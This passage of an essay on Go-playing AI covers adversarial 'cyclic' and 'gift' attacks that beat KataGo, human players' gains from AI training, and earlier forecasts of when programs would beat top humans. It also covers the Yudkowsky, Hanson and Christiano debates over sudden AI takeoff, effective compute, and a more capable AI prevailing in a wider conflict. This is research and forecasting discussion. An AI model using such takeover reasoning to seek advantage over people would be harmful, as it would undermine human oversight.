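Adversaries like this can be very bad at ordinary Go. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers, won by 253.5 and 314.5 points against another of their adversaries, which had exploited KataGo's habit of passing too early. Yet the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would rate it more than 600 Elo points higher. No set of ratings can represent results in which KataGo beats people, people beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

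More search helped KataGo only partly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, nearly four times the search reported in Seoul.

A different network design didn't remove the weakness either. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against FAR AI's transformer program at 512 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that after further training against that program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer program was playing at about the level of the best humans. Cyclic attacks also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and others.

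KataGo's developers began adding positions from cyclic attacks to its training in December 2022. A year later the researchers attacked the retrained network and found that a modified cyclic attack still worked. They also found a new one, which they call the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

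Morse says that the most obvious attacks no longer work and that Shin used none of them. He expects many others to exist, though they would be harder for people to understand than the cyclic attack, and thinks they matter little because the developers can train the program to resist each one. That is a reasonable view if the goal is a strong training partner. But a rating from ordinary games is the wrong measure for someone who needs a program that never fails badly, because it averages over the positions that ordinary opponents reach, while an adversary looks for positions the program plays badly. We don't know how many of those remain after three years of further training.

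Shin's forecast has a milder version of the same problem. If a player has a 10% chance in a fight and a 60 to 70% chance in a quiet game, no single handicap against KataGo describes their strength in both.

### The best humans have improved too

The distance from human level to the ceiling also depends on when the humans played. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed comparatively little for the first 66 years, then improved substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

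An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that AlphaGo's games alone changed professionals' play little. Their moves became clearly closer to AI's once they had open-source programs that could analyze any position. The improvement was mostly in the first 50 moves, and the study found no such change in moves 51 to 140.

Both studies use an AI program to judge play, so a professional who memorises the openings a program rates highly will score better even if those moves win no more games than the old ones. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but professionals have little doubt that it is real. Shin says that AI has enormously improved opening and endgame play, though the middle game still decides the result. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, thinks that without the past ten years of learning from AI,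 even three stones would have been difficult.

If Park is right, human training has cut the programs' lead by at least half a stone, or several hundred Elo points at this level. Professionals now train with programs like KataGo every day, and Shin's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. In the second game in Seoul, KataGo and Shin played one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences known. Morse says that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo. Shin got through more than 50 moves without an error, by which point a quarter of the board was settled.

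## How well did the curve work for forecasting, in Go and for AI in general?

In the ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, several people forecast when a program would beat the best humans. They disagreed widely about how much programs would improve with more computation.

### The forecasts before AlphaGo

Feng-hsiung Hsu was the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu predicted that a world-champion Go machine would be built within ten years and would use brute force, examining almost every line of play to a fixed depth. Chess programs' ratings had risen almost linearly with depth, by 200 to 300 points for each extra move. Hsu assumed that Go programs would improve the same way once they could look as far ahead as Deep Blue, typically twelve moves counting both sides.

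A Go player has about 200 choices per turn, far more than a chess player. Hsu expected that two standard ways of skipping unpromising lines would cut the number a program had to consider to about the fourth root of 200, which is just under four. Looking twelve moves ahead would then mean searching about 200³, or 8 million, positions.

Judging those positions was harder. Working out whether a single group of stones survives can require searching up to a million further positions, and a board may hold ten or more groups that affect one another. Hsu hoped that a program could store and reuse its answers, so that judging a whole position would also require searching no more than a million. A machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would make up for that extra work. Better chips, running 480 of them together, and another decade of progress would each contribute a factor of 100.

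Hsu got the date right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years after his prediction, but it won by a different method than he expected. His gut feeling was that top-level play would take a trillion positions a second, but KataGo's 2022 network matches the human record with about 85 visits a move. He wrongly assumed that fast search could replace good judgment in Go, as it had in chess.

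Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, instead made a forecast from how playing strength had grown over time. According to Brundage, Yamashita extended that trend in 2011 and expected superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* shows a similar trend for the program Zen, which reached 1 dan on the server KGS in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

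By 2011 Zen had gained three grades in two years. At that pace it would need four more years to reach 10 dan, roughly the world champion's level. This estimate assumes that each grade is an equal step in strength, as KGS treats them from 2 dan up. Under the European formula, the steps get larger towards the top. By that measure Zen had gained only 350 Elo points in the two years and had about 1,340 to go, which would take between seven and eight years at the same pace.

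Extending a trend over time assumes only that hardware and programming together keep adding strength at the same rate, without a separate assumption about computation. But progress on KGS slowed after Yamashita's forecast, and then neural networks and large clusters more than made up for the delay. The forecast was nearly right because the slowdown and the later speedup offset each other.

People who made forecasts during the slowdown were more pessimistic. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected Monte Carlo programs to match the top humans "eventually" if programmers added a little more knowledge of Go, but they gave no date. That year Rémi Coulom told a reporter that a program might beat a professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade, assuming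 that programs would keep improving by one dan a year. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that many people had expected such a win to take at least another ten years.

Coulom was largely right about returns to computation. He thought that even a million-fold speedup would not make Crazy Stone stronger than professionals, and the measurements on Monte Carlo programs support him. His estimate failed because a better algorithm arrived much sooner than he expected.

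Signs of that algorithm appeared within months. In December 2014 DeepMind released a paper on a neural network that played Go well with no search at all. Irpan (2016) cites this paper as the reason AlphaGo came as no surprise. Some experts also did not expect a long wait. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling predicted five years at most. Around the same time, game-AI experts at a gathering agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

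### A projection from AlphaGo's own curve

Brundage made his forecast shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Unlike earlier forecasters, he had ratings for the program itself on different amounts of hardware. DeepMind's hardware table gave these ratings at two seconds a move. Brundage extended the trend to the rough equivalent of five minutes a move and got a rating of about 3,500, the same as his figure for Lee.

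Going from two seconds to five minutes takes 7.2 doublings. Starting from the largest cluster's rating of 3,168, the projection requires about 46 Elo points per doubling. AlphaGo had gained an average of 54 points per doubling between 8 and 280 GPUs, and 42 per doubling in the last step. Brundage warned that returns might change at higher skill levels, but argued that a naive model is often better than none.

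The projection alone implied an even match. Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning because DeepMind was also improving the program. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put its chance at about 65%. AlphaGo won four games to one.

In DeepMind's later tournament, the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739 with only five seconds a move. At that rating, it would be expected to win 80% of its games against a player rated 3,500. Longer thinking time can't explain the rating, so the improvement must have come from better networks and faster chips. The assumption about constant returns remains untested, because nobody seems to have run the earlier version at five minutes a move.

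### Did AlphaGo pass through human level in a week?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long argued that machines could overtake humans very quickly, saw AlphaGo as a small-scale example. During the match, he wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that human-equivalent skill is a small and undistinguished region among all possible levels. DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had been exactly as strong as Lee by then. He wrote that programs had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January".

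The ratings support the date he gave better than his figure of one week. The distributed version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee in March was rated 3,739. If AlphaGo improved steadily over those five months, it passed 3,500 in January and was within 100 points of that level for about seven weeks.

Lee's win in the fourth game made Yudkowsky qualify his account. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing some moves that looked stupid because people couldn't understand them and a few that really were stupid. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit. Chess programs had left this window years before, but he now thought it might generally be wider than he had supposed. The cyclic attack on KataGo supports this, because a person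 could still learn it and win years after programs had surpassed everyone in ordinary games.

Yudkowsky also saw a break from trend, in which one company had a big insight and jumped ahead of everyone else without buying parts from rival Go programmers. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little new technology. A list of its technical precursors would show gradual progress, even though a graph of playing strength would not.

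Issawiki raises the questions of whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind and how good DeepMind's second-best design was. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed partly answer these questions. They show that intermediate strengths were possible, but not what DeepMind tried while developing AlphaGo or how long each step took.

### Hanson's reply: Go is too narrow

Yudkowsky had been debating the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM" and had mostly argued that it could happen through self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that Go had produced something similar without self-improvement. In two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far stronger than any human. AlphaGo Zero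 had also discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, although Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design.

Yudkowsky didn't say he had predicted this. He had bet against such fast progress and lost money.

Hanson replied that one small team can often make a large improvement to a single product. A nation's output is the sum of many products, so no single innovation changes it much. A Go program is like a product, while a system that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation. AlphaGo could therefore be an ordinary large improvement to a product, which would be very weak evidence about general AI.

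Hanson pointed out that computer scientists already had simple methods that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that none had come close to general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero was another such method. Most software needs complicated combinations of these tools, and he expected general AI to need them too. He asked for a dataset of software projects showing that AI innovations were unusually large and general.

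Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But he argued that people also had the whole game in front of them, and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero surpassed in three days. A reader added that AlphaGo Zero replaced many specialised parts with a single network, which is at least some evidence about how much complexity a strong system needs.

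Later progress supports parts of both positions. Yudkowsky has since written that general abilities needed even less complicated designs than he had argued, and that adding computation alone improved them quickly. This weakens Hanson's comparison with sorting and line-fitting. But several companies now offer competing general models, which fits Hanson's expectation of many teams better than the idea of a single project far ahead of the rest of the world.

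### Christiano's reply: hardly anyone had invested in Go

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different explanation in a September 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said Go programs had improved quickly because there had been "extremely little investment" in them before. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, by Brundage's count, while Facebook's rival project had one or two.

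Christiano first estimated the jump in stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from extra hardware, so its strength was close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero then gained about eight more stones, which put DeepMind roughly five years ahead of its nearest competition.

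Yudkowsky objected that someone could have chosen stones as the unit afterwards because they made the progress look predictable. Christiano explained that a "stone" meant a fixed 230 Elo points, as in DeepMind's paper, and redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. After allowing for extra hardware during play and for exaggerated self-play ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

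Christiano and Yudkowsky now largely agreed about the size of the jump, but disagreed about what it implied for AI. Christiano argued that an innovation can make a sudden difference when few people are working on a problem, but that its effect on the world usually starts small. By the time a technology becomes an industry that matters economically, he said, many companies are investing in it and progress is smoother. He thought deep learning was already becoming such an industry, and asked Yudkowsky for near-term predictions that would distinguish their views.

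Yudkowsky doubted that investors look far enough ahead to smooth out progress. He expected advanced AI to differ from earlier technologies, and compared it to the first aeroplane rather than to an industry's total output. A commenter quoting Yudkowsky suggested that a jump could happen even in a competitive industry if companies all pursued a shallow kind of AI that makes money early and neglected a deeper kind that is worth little until it is nearly complete.

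KataGo's low training costs complicate Christiano's explanation. Once people knew the method, a small team could surpass human players without a large company's computers. But somebody had to find the method first, and Christiano is right that few people were working on it.

### What carries over from Go?

Diminishing returns don't by themselves keep an AI at human level for long. On a log-linear curve, the time it spends there is

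years in the human range = width of the range in Elo points / (points per doubling × doublings per year)

The best humans at Go are about 1,690 points stronger than a good amateur. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of computation adds a fixed number of points, so the time a program takes to cross that range depends on that number and on how fast computation grows. If only hardware improves, doubling every two years, and each doubling adds 100 points, it takes 34 years. If computation and better methods together are equivalent to 15 times more computation each year, or 3.9 doublings, it takes about seven years at 60 points per doubling and just over two at 200.

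A general system may take longer to cross the human range because its skills are uneven. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander considers a self-driving car that has faster reflexes than any person but more trouble with ice or animals on the road. Its overall performance can stay within the human range for years even if each skill crosses that range quickly. Alexander still found it surprising that such averages would land in the human range so often.

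Extra computation is also unusually useful in Go because the rules are fixed, so a program can compute exactly which position follows each move. MuZero had to learn how Atari games respond to its actions, and longer searches barely helped it there. A system that plans a business or a medical treatment also has to rely on an imperfect model, so longer planning may only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

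Feedback is also easy to get in Go, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. Mathematics and programming are the most similar to Go in this respect, since a computer can check a proof or run a program. In biology, getting a result may take months of laboratory work. A system that learns mostly from human writing may also improve more slowly once it matches the people who wrote it, whereas AlphaGo Zero passed human level without training on any human games.

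The ceiling in Go also lets a small handicap make up for a large gap in skill. Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, although KataGo would almost never lose an even game to him. This is only weak evidence that people with a modest advantage in resources could hold their own against a much more capable AI, because Go's rules keep the handicap small and limit players to a board and a fixed set of moves. In a wider conflict, the more capable side could look for new resources or choose where to compete.

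### Effective computation and the human range

Recent forecasts often combine hardware and better methods in one quantity, effective compute, which measures how much more computation the old methods would need to match a new system. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) estimates what a tenfold increase would add once AI matches top human professionals. The guess is about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a profession, along with three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast.

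Most of the evidence comes from language models. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams that people also take. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 improved by about the same amount from one model to the next in competitive programming and mathematics.

AlphaGo Zero seems to have improved faster, by two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above that of the best. It gained 1.9 standard deviations with less than three times the computation. Redwood Research lowers the resulting estimate because a single run can make progress look too fast. It also says that without search during play, the rate might be closer to one standard deviation per tenfold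 increase.

In Elo terms, the network gained about 1,130 points per doubling of training over the same stretch. If it was at about 30 kyu at hour 3, when it played like a beginner, it gained roughly 910 points per doubling from then until hour 15. The 30 kyu rating is a guess and the others were read off a graph by eye, so the difference is too small to be good evidence of a sharp transition at human level.

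Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. If effective compute grows 15-fold each year, as Redwood Research assumes for recent progress, an AI that improves by 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase would go from the median to the level of the best person in about three and a half years. At AlphaGo Zero's rate, it would take one to two years.

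Test results up to 2026 are closer to the slower rate. In the TrackingAI project, the best scores on IQ-style questions kept off the internet rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or roughly one standard deviation a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Such tests may understate progress, because a model that already solves one kind of puzzle perfectly can't raise its score there, while its weaker skills still lower its total.

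Redwood Research also uses Go to argue that gains can continue well above human level. It argues that today's best methods, with 10²⁵ operations of training, would produce a Go program that could easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. That would use perhaps 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute at which programs first beat the best human. For other fields, it compares what the best people achieve with what merely good ones do. Top AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, so returns in AI research probably don't stop at human level, but they could fall sharply not far beyond it.
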